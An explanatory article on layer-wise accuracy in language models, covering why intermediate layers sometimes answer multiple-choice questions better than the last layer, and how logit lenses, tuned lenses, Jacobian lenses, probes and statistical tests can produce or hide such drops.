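# Accuracy drops in the final layers of pretrained language models

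## What does it mean for accuracy to fall in a model's last layers?

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind current chatbots, processes text through a series of layers and gives its answer from the last one. Researchers can also extract an answer from any earlier layer, and these answers usually become more accurate with depth. On some tasks, though, accuracy rises through most of the layers and then falls near the end, so an intermediate layer gives the correct answer more often than the last layer does.

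In this invented example, a 32-layer model receives the question "Which planet has the hottest surface?" with four lettered options. The correct answer is B, Venus.

| Option | Logit after layer 26 | Probability | Logit after layer 32 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Mercury | 1.0 | 0.11 | 4.0 | 0.59 |
| B, Venus | 3.0 | 0.79 | 3.5 | 0.36 |
| C, Earth | 0.0 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| D, Mars | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

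After layer 26 the correct option leads comfortably. After layer 32 Mercury leads, and the model answers A.

### From tokens to an answer

The model begins by splitting the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers), and the layers then modify these vectors. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent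 Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*,

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is the output that the layer adds to it.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the last position of the prompt, rescales it (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The table above applies softmax to the four letters alone, whereas a real model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. Softmax preserves order, so the option with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

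Layers only add to the stream, so a late layer can change the answer without erasing anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some components do delete information. The change of answer in the invented example needs no deletion. The last six layers raise the logit for Venus slightly, from 3.0 to 3.5, but they raise the logit for Mercury much more, so Mercury overtakes Venus.

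Users see only the answer from layer 32. To measure accuracy at layer 26, an experimenter saves the vector at that layer and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it, a technique called the logit lens. At the last layer, the lens's answer matches the model's output; *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word backfire, confirmed this for every prompt it used. At every other layer, the lens extracts an answer that the model never produced, so a drop in accuracy always compares a real answer with an extracted one. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains such tools to non-experts, cautions that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses internally.

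### The peak-to-final drop

One reversed question is an override: an intermediate layer favours the correct answer and later layers replace it with a wrong one. A drop is a property of a whole set of questions. Accuracy at a layer is the share of questions on which the correct option ranks first there, and the peak-to-final drop is accuracy at the best layer minus accuracy at the last layer, with the same method of reading at both. Here is a second set of invented figures, for 100 questions with four options each:

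| Layer | 8 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Layer 26 is the best, so the drop is 0.66 − 0.60 = 0.06, or six percentage points. This is a net figure, so the last layers might have made six correct answers wrong and corrected none, or made fourteen wrong and corrected eight. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases. The drop can never be negative, because the last layer is itself a candidate for best layer. With few questions, chance alone will usually put some layer slightly above the last.

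Published results do not always give the peak-to-final drop directly. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) compares accuracy at the last layer with accuracy at the layer where a model's eventual choice among four options jumps up the ranking. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 100 questions from the graduate-level test SuperGPQA, accuracy was 0.41 at that layer (layer 23) and 0.32 at the last. The best layer must have scored at least 0.41, so the peak-to-final drop was at least nine points. On the other three question sets, the same model gained between 14 and 17 points from the corresponding layer to the last. The same model can therefore lose accuracy in its late layers on one task and not on another.

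### Four claims about earlier layers

Four different findings can all appear under the description "earlier layers do better":

- The lens claim: the model's own final normalisation and unembedding rank the correct answer first more often at an earlier layer than at the last.
- The probe claim: a probe, meaning a small classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations, predicts the correct label more often from an earlier layer.
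- The embedding claim: activations from an earlier layer make better text embeddings, which are vectors that stand for a whole text in tasks such as clustering or judging similarity.
- The removal claim: the model scores higher once someone takes late layers out.

Each has some support, and none of them implies another.

A lens applies the same fixed matrix at every layer, while a probe is trained separately at each layer to find the information, and their results can differ greatly. In a study of counting, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a probe recovered the number of items almost perfectly (an R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect), but the logit lens on the same vectors was right at most 23.4% of the time. Those vectors were averages over several positions, so they don't exist at any single point in the model. At the position where the model gives its answer, the lens did better,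 with 41.6% accuracy at layer 26 and 38.6% at layer 35, the last. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a similar gap for geography questions, where a small neural network used as a probe reached perfect accuracy and the lens reached 28.0%. In that study, which mainly used the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy peaked at layers 23 to 24 for four of the five families of tasks.

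A probe can succeed at a layer where a lens fails, and lens accuracy can fall from one layer to the next while probe accuracy holds. Suppose the last layers add the same small bonus to option A on every question. The lens then picks A on some questions where the correct option had only a slight lead, so lens accuracy falls. A probe trained on the last layer would learn to correct for the constant bonus, and its accuracy would not fall.

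Probe accuracy can fall in the last layers. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) trained linear probes on six models and found that accuracy peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the stack, then fell by 0.07 to 0.12 towards the last layer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes that had to predict a model's final answer from the first few tokens of its written reasoning also did best between the middle and the end. A good probe result shows that the information is available, but, as Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) stress in *What do your logits know?*, it does not show that the model uses that information to reach its output. A model with an excellent probe score at mid-depth might answer at random if its computation stopped there.

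The claim about embeddings has the broadest evidence but is the least informative about whether a model answers correctly. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several kinds of language model on 32 embedding tasks. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *ReverseEOL* (2026) also got worse results from the last layer in three models of about 7 billion parameters, but there the second-to-last layer was usually the best or close to it. Embedding tests check, for instance, whether two sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, and don't require the model to answer questions. A last layer that specialises in choosing the next token may do poorly on these tests and still pick the right option on an exam.

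The lens claim and the removal claim are the same when the answer is a single token. Belrose and colleagues describe the logit lens as the full model with the outputs of all later layers set to zero, so cutting every layer after layer 26 gives exactly the lens reading at layer 26. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested this kind of removal on GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, using 14 text-classification datasets. When the worked examples in the prompt had wrong labels, zeroing every layer after layer 16 raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%, after a correction for the model's preferences among labels. With correct labels, it reduced accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%, so the late layers lowered accuracy only when the prompt was misleading.

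The equivalence no longer holds when someone removes a few layers and keeps those above them. The layers above then receive vectors unlike those they received in training, and lens accuracy does not predict the result. Removing earlier layers can also improve accuracy. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) repeatedly deleted the layer whose removal most improved accuracy on a validation set. Removing one layer raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hard school-maths problems from 39.0% to 59.0%. The gains in mathematics came from removing early and middle layers, such as Llama's layer 3. Gains on knowledge questions were smaller and came more from removing later layers.

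### Base models and later training

A model's stage of training also matters. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and has not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

Most models that the public uses then go through post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example prompts paired with desired responses, which the model learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes SFT as imitating demonstrated reasoning and reinforcement learning as exploring strategies with the help of a reward.

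In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which responses people prefer, usually through a second model trained to predict their ratings. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, such as maths solutions or code that must pass tests, a program can verify the result. Developers often combine these methods. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and tended to produce badly structured output and mixed languages.

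A late drop in a post-trained model could come from any of these stages. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used only instruction-tuned models, and so did Naim and colleagues in their main experiments, so we can't attribute a drop to pretraining from either set of results. GPT-J, by contrast, is a base model. Halawi and colleagues found the late drop under misleading prompts in eight pretrained models and in instruction-tuned versions of three of them, so at least that drop can occur without post-training.

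### The picture of a guess refined layer by layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Nostalgebraist took the step that converts the last layer's vector into token scores and applied it to vectors from earlier layers. The results were often readable. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, and the layers after them gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the model usually had what the post calls a "pretty good guess", which later layers refined.

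Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the lens might work. First, each layer adds to its input, so by default the vectors keep the same meaning from one layer to the next. Second, the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. Nostalgebraist also described the lens as a partial view, since the activations may hold information that does not show up as scores over tokens.

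Later work mostly fits the picture of gradual refinement. Using an improved lens, Belrose and colleagues found that predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final output and that successive layers predict the actual next token better. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that the last layer sharpens the prediction by removing leftover features that only add noise. *Darkness Visible* (2026) scored a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens and found that lens accuracy never fell from one layer to the next. The last layer raised it from 34.4% to 39.0%.

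A late fall in accuracy is surprising given these results, but it contradicts them less than it seems to, because nostalgebraist's plots mostly measured how close each layer came to the model's final guess, whether or not that guess was right. After "model with 175", for example, GPT-2's intermediate guess was "million" and its final guess was a comma, while the true continuation was "billion". When the final guess is wrong, the model can converge steadily towards it and lose a correct answer it had in an earlier layer. A fall in average accuracy is harder to explain, because pretraining adjusts every layer to improve the last layer's prediction.

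## How is accuracy measured at each layer, and what can go wrong?

A drop in accuracy in the final layers can come from the model or from the measurement. To measure accuracy at a given layer, an experimenter has to turn that layer's vectors into answers, decide which tokens count as answers, and compare the score with those of other layers on a limited number of questions. A mistake in any of these steps can make a drop appear in the results when the model has none, or hide a real one.

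### The logit lens

Written as a formula, the logit lens is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at the answer position after layer $\ell$, norm is the final normalisation, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix.

Implementations differ. For example, the formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) leaves out the normalisation. In many current models, this step divides the vector by its overall size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. The division doesn't change how the tokens rank, but the gains can, so a lens without them may rank the tokens differently from the model even at the last layer.

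The opposite mistake is to normalise the last layer twice. The Hugging Face Transformers library can return a list of vectors, one per layer, and for many models the last vector has already gone through the final normalisation. Code that treats every vector alike will normalise it again. Suppose the last-layer vector is (1, 5), the gains are 2 and 0.5, and the two entries become the logits for options A and B. Ignoring the common scale, one normalisation gives (2, 2.5), so B has the higher logit. A second gives (4, 1.25), so A does. This error affects only the last layer, so it can look exactly like a late drop in accuracy. To rule it out, the experimenter can check that the lens's logits at the last layer match the model's own.

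Even a correct implementation relies on intermediate layers representing tokens in the same way as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found large departures from this. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they compared the average probability the lens assigned to each token with the average from the final layer. At most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the most recent input token.

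Such errors usually lower accuracy at intermediate layers, which makes a late drop harder to see, but they can also create an apparent drop. If the lens at layer 20 gives B as the answer to every question, and B is correct for 40% of them, layer 20 will score 40% even if it holds no information about the subject.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct this mismatch. For each layer they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which together convert the layer's vector into the form that the unembedding expects:

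$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model's own weights stay fixed. At the start of training, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ leave the vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the final layer's distribution $p_L$ and the lens's distribution $p_\ell$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, p_\ell) = \sum_v p_L(v)\,\log\frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

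where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each and tested the lens on separate text. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and better at predicting the next token.

This formula doesn't include the correct answer, because the tuned lens is trained to match the last layer's output. In the invented question about the hottest planet, the last layer gave the wrong answer, Mercury, a probability of 0.59, so the tuned lens at layer 26 is trained to give Mercury 0.59 as well. If the vector at layer 26 contains any information that predicts the later layers' output of Mercury, the lens can learn to use it, which moves the intermediate answer towards the final mistake. A tuned lens may therefore hide a late drop in accuracy. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*,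 a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, reports a similar problem. When a prompt required an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip that step and show the final output.

The tuned lens does not always hide a drop, though. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt's experiment in which the worked examples had wrong labels. On SICK, a test of how the meanings of two sentences relate, accuracy in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The lens can only use information already in a layer's vector, and it was trained on general text, where prompts full of wrong labels are presumably rare.

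Training a tuned lens on a benchmark's own prompts could make it better at reproducing the model's mistakes on that benchmark. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) trained lenses on prompts from the yes/no question set BoolQ and evaluated them on 100 others. Its results differed little between the tuned lens and the logit lens, but this was an exploratory check with a single training run and did not examine late drops. A drop that appears under both lenses is more convincing than one that appears only under the logit lens. In the latter case, the logit lens may have decoded the layers inaccurately, or the tuned lens may have reproduced the model's final errors.

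### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues also introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It estimates how a vector at one layer influences what the model goes on to write. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would change the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

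$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The J-lens then computes $W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is the ordinary logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that $J_\ell$ is always the identity at the last layer, so the two lenses give the same result there.

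The average includes later positions, so a token ranks high in the J-lens if the vector tends to make the model write it at some point, not necessarily next. *Silent Alarm* (2026) therefore advises against treating the output as a next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting, and applied the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". Early layers gave "arithmetic" and "math", later ones gave "nine" and then "seven", and the last few gave "edly", the rest of the word. Scoring each layer by whether "seven" came first would show a drop in accuracy in the last layers, even though the model had made no mistake.

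Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens agrees closely with the logit lens in the last several layers, so it adds little to measurements there. In earlier layers, the J-lens gave readable results and the logit lens often did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that the J-lens mostly works with single tokens and performs best within a certain range of layers.

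A small independent test did not find that advantage in GPT-2. On 60 prompts, the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens isn't meant to predict the next token, but it also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have an advantage. But the test calculated its averages from only 30 text sequences, and 150 in a repeat, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000. Belrose and colleagues had also found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, so the J-lens had less to correct. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, presents a small example that does work on an open model.

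So the GPT-2 result doesn't refute the claims about larger models, but it is a reason to compare the two lenses on each new model. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, applied both lenses to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

### Probes

For every possible label $c$, such as the letters A to D, a linear probe has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and it predicts

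$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h_\ell + b_c)$$

The experimenter runs the model on questions with known answers, saves the vectors from one layer, and splits the questions into two groups. They fit the probe on one group and measure its accuracy on the other, then repeat this for every layer.

The separate test group matters because these vectors have thousands of entries, so a probe can memorise its training questions. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained four probes of increasing size to predict the answer to a puzzle before the model, Qwen3.5-4B, had written any reasoning. Accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 0.300 with the smallest probe to 0.959 with the largest, which had 6.3 million weights. On new puzzles, accuracy stayed between 0.157 and 0.193, close to the chance level of 0.176.

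Experimenters can also check a probe by training it again on shuffled labels, known as control labels. If the probe still beats chance, it is using some regularity unrelated to the question, or the estimate of chance was wrong. In another of their experiments, Han and colleagues predicted which of three remaining answer options a model would mention next. With shuffled labels the probe scored 0.426, well above the expected one third, because models tend to discuss options in order. Han and colleagues therefore did not count that experiment as evidence. They also cite the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which test whether a probe's success comes from the model's vectors or from the probe's capacity to learn.

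If lens accuracy is high, the answer can be decoded from the layer with a linear classifier, because a lens that ranks four letters is itself a linear classifier of the normalised vector, with weights that come from the unembedding matrix. Kongmanee (2025) points out in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that the answer can also be decodable when lens accuracy is low.

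In an invented example, the vector has two numbers. The unembedding uses only the first number, and a positive value favours A. The second number is positive whenever B is correct and negative whenever A is correct, and the probe has learned this from its training questions. On a new question, the vector is (0.5, 2) and the correct answer is B.

| Reading | Weights for A | Weights for B | Score for A | Score for B | Answer |
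|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | A, wrong |
| Probe | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | −2 | 2 | B, right |

Normalisation would divide both numbers by the same amount, so neither answer would change. If a later layer uses the second number to subtract 3 from the first, the lens and the model will also output B. Otherwise, the model will output A even though its vectors contain the correct answer.

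Kongmanee adds that high probe accuracy is often too easy to achieve, particularly in simple classification tasks. What a probe's accuracy means also depends on its label. Some experimenters train probes to predict the correct answer, and others train them to predict the model's final answer. The two answers differ on every question the model gets wrong, and only a probe for the correct answer can show a loss of accuracy in the sense used here.

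### The final answer and the next mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers often apply probes in the middle of this text. Just before the model writes a candidate answer, its vector has to contain the information needed to produce that answer. If the candidate is also the final answer, a probe may succeed only because the model is about to write the word.

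Han and colleagues tested this at moments when the model was about to name a candidate that differed from its final answer. Their main task consists of artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They took 353 puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved correctly after first naming a wrong candidate, and saved the vector at the token just before the first wrong name. They then trained two probes of the same design on these vectors, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

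The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance, a difference too small to pass the threshold set in advance. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the probes were right 86.7% of the time for the next name and 24.0% for the final answer.

These vectors came from layer 32, the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, whose output is used to predict the next token. To check whether the result was specific to that layer, Han and colleagues also trained probes at four earlier layers. At layer 16, the probes could read neither the next name nor the final answer. From layer 20 onwards, they could read the next name at least 90% of the time, but their accuracy on the final answer stayed near chance. The late layers therefore did not lose a final answer that the probes could read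 earlier at these positions.

The probe might also have been too weak to find the final answer. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the vectors. The probe then found the answer 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength and 31.7% of the time at a tenth of that strength. It could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of the form they added, but the model might store its answer in some other form.

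An exploratory follow-up experiment replaced the layer-20 vector before one candidate's name with a vector from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

The pattern reversed in a different setting. Han and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and tested them on 467 questions. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the next mention beat its baseline by 23. On questions that the model got wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

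This confusion matters less when a prompt ends where the answer letter should come, because the next token is then the final answer. For probes in the middle of written reasoning, Han and colleagues recommend training a second probe on the next mention and reporting both results.

### Which tokens count as an answer?

A lens gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to decide how many of them to compare. A question can be counted as correct only if the right option letter has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, or whenever it beats the other option letters, even if some other token has a higher logit.

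The choice can determine whether a drop appears. A base model that has just read "Answer:" might put the letter on a new line, because many documents are laid out that way. These probabilities are invented:

| Next token | After layer 28 | After layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| New line | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Layer 28 is right and layer 32 is wrong when the prediction can be any token in the vocabulary, but both are right when it is limited to the four letters. The last layers have changed the model's prediction about the layout without changing its answer to the question.

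Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal avoided this problem by ranking only the four letters and ending their prompt with an opening bracket, after which a letter is the natural next token. But ranking only the options returns an answer even when the model would write something else.

Comparing only the permitted answers can hide the fact that a model is answering a different question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question and asked models how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, permitting only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Comparing only those numbers still produced forecasts, but across three Qwen3 models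 they were no better than chance at ranking which questions the reader would get right (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is chance). The AUC rose to 0.62 when Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". They tested chat models, so their figures don't show how often base models have the same problem.

They recommend reporting the option mass, which is the total probability of the options' first tokens, and treating a value below 0.5 as a warning. A ranking can still be informative when the option mass is low. In another of their tests, on trivia questions, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below one in ten million, but their relative probabilities still distinguished the models' correct answers from their wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. A lens at an intermediate layer may likewise rank the options well while giving them very little probability,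 so the experimenter has to check the ranking itself.

Counting only one spelling of each option can also change the result. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that intermediate layers might favour "b" or "second" where they counted only "B". Suppose a layer gives "B" a probability of 0.30, "A" 0.28, "a" 0.10 and "b" 0.02. The top token is "B", but option A has 0.38 in total and option B has 0.32. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many cases in which combining equivalent tokens changed the top answer. Experimenters who combine tokens should add their probabilities, since adding logits amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

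Even the labels on the answer options affect measured accuracy. On 100 science questions with lettered options, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal measured accuracies of 0.70 at layer 25 of Qwen3-4B and 0.72 at the last layer. When the options had roman numerals instead, the accuracies on the same questions were 0.57 and 0.77. So most of the apparent benefit of the later layers depended on the labels.

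When a model reliably follows the answer format, the scoring method may matter little at the last layer. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, scored 100 items in two ways, by the first token the model generated and by its most probable option letter. For both Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, the confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlapped. This agreement does not extend to earlier layers, where the lens may give high probability to tokens the model would never generate.

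Answers of several tokens need more work, because one reading gives probabilities for only one token. The probability of a two-token answer is

$$P(w_1 w_2) = P(w_1)\,P(w_2 \mid w_1)$$

To calculate this product at layer 20, the experimenter reads the probability of $w_1$ at that layer, adds $w_1$ to the prompt, and reads the probability of $w_2$ at layer 20 of the new position. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) uses the product on models' outputs for two-digit numbers. It counts "2" as an answer only when the reply ends there, since the same token also begins "20". The product tends to favour short answers because longer ones multiply more probabilities.

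*Silent Dissent* approximates a name's rank at each layer by taking the best rank among the first tokens of its important words. It discards any token shared by two of the candidates it is comparing, because otherwise a high rank for "New" would count towards both New York and New Delhi.

### How much of the peak is luck?

The best layer in a peak-to-final drop owes its score partly to luck. If a layer's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in its score, is

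$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

for a true accuracy of 60% and 100 questions. That is 4.9 percentage points.

Suppose ten layers all have a true accuracy of 60% and their chance errors are independent. The largest of ten independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer would score about 67.5%, while the last layer would average 60%. An experimenter who compared the two would find an average drop of 7.5 points, even though all the layers are equally accurate.

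Real layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and get mostly the same questions right, so their scores rise and fall together. If every pair of layers has the same correlation $\rho$, the expected bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 7.5 points to about 3.4. Using more questions also reduces the bias, to about 1.1 points with 1,000 questions and the same correlation.

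The simplest remedy is to choose the best layer using one set of questions, then compare its accuracy with the last layer's on a different set. Luck on the first set then doesn't inflate the chosen layer's score on the second. Unlike the ordinary peak-to-final drop, this estimate can be negative, and we would expect it to be negative fairly often if the layers were equally good.

The two layers should also be compared question by question, which is called a paired comparison. Only the questions that exactly one layer gets right can show which layer is better. If neither layer is better, each of these questions is equally likely to be one that the first layer got right or one that the second did, which is the idea behind McNemar's test.

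Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal reported a nine-point fall for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 SuperGPQA questions, without confidence intervals. How easily chance could explain the fall depends on how many answers the last layers changed in each direction. If they made nine correct answers wrong and corrected none, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in either direction with a probability of 0.004. If they made 20 wrong and corrected 11, the probability would be 0.15.

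Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not choose layer 23, the earlier layer, for its accuracy, so the choice of layer introduces less selection bias. But this drop was the largest among 16 combinations of model and question set, and the largest of 16 results also tends to be exaggerated. Comparing layer 23 with the last layer on about 300 new questions would be enough to detect a true nine-point drop four times out of five, even if 31% of answers changed between the two layers.

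## How large is the drop, and where does it appear?

In published logit-lens results on ordinary multiple-choice questions, a language model's last layer usually scores higher than the earlier layers reported. Few exceptions are known, and most come from small tests or misleading prompts. Drops in the final layers are more common with probes and text embeddings, but those methods don't measure the answers a model gives.

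### Lens accuracy in instruction-tuned models

The most detailed figures come from Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama, Granite and Mistral with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 100 questions from each of four sets: CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge; QASC, which tests science questions that require combining several facts; MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam; and SuperGPQA. They cut every question to four options, so guessing would score 25%.

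For each model and question set, they located what they call the hard decision layer. They took the option that the model eventually chose on each question and followed its rank among the four options from layer to layer, with 1 as the top rank. If $\bar r_\ell$ is the average of these ranks at layer $\ell$, the hard decision layer is the one where it improves most:

$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_\ell\,\left(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\right)$$

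In most cases, accuracy was close to chance before the decision layer. The table gives accuracy at that layer and then at the last layer.

| Model (number of layers) | Decision layer | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (36) | 25 | 0.87 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 18; 23 on SuperGPQA | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.59 → 0.74 | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.41 → 0.32 |
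| Granite-3.3-2B (40) | 32; 33 on SuperGPQA | 0.56 → 0.72 | 0.51 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.36 → 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B (32) | 20 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.37 |

Accuracy rose in 14 of the 16 combinations, and the average gain across all 16 was 6.4 points. Accuracy fell by one point for Qwen on CommonsenseQA and by nine points for Llama on SuperGPQA.

Qwen's one-point fall is one question out of 100. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also report the mean and standard deviation of the eventual answer's rank at the decision layer. For Qwen on CommonsenseQA the mean was 1.01, so the eventual answer already ranked first on 99 of the 100 questions and second on the other. By the same calculation, the leading option at layer 25 differed from the final one on four to seven questions on Qwen's three other sets. Qwen's later layers changed too few answers to lower its accuracy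 by much.

Llama's answers on SuperGPQA were far less settled. There the mean rank was 1.58 and the standard deviation 0.89, which implies that the leading option at layer 23 differed from the final answer on between 31 and 40 of the 100 questions. The loss of nine correct answers is the net result of all these changes. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of their difference would be

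$$\sqrt{\frac{0.41\times 0.59}{100}+\frac{0.32\times 0.68}{100}}\approx 0.068$$

The drop is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. Both layers were tested on the same questions, so a paired test could be more sensitive. But it would reach the usual 5% threshold only if roughly half or more of the changed answers went from one wrong option to another.

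These figures also don't show the true peak. Llama's usual decision layer is 56% of the way through the model, well before the late layers. Its accuracy on QASC rose from 0.59 at layer 18 to 0.74 at the last layer, but it could have reached, say, 0.78 at layer 28 and then fallen. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal write that performance stabilises after the decision layer, which describes Qwen well but not Llama. They also suggest that developers could remove the layers after the decision layer without losing performance on multiple-choice tasks. For Llama, stopping at layer 18 would lower accuracy considerably on three of the four sets.

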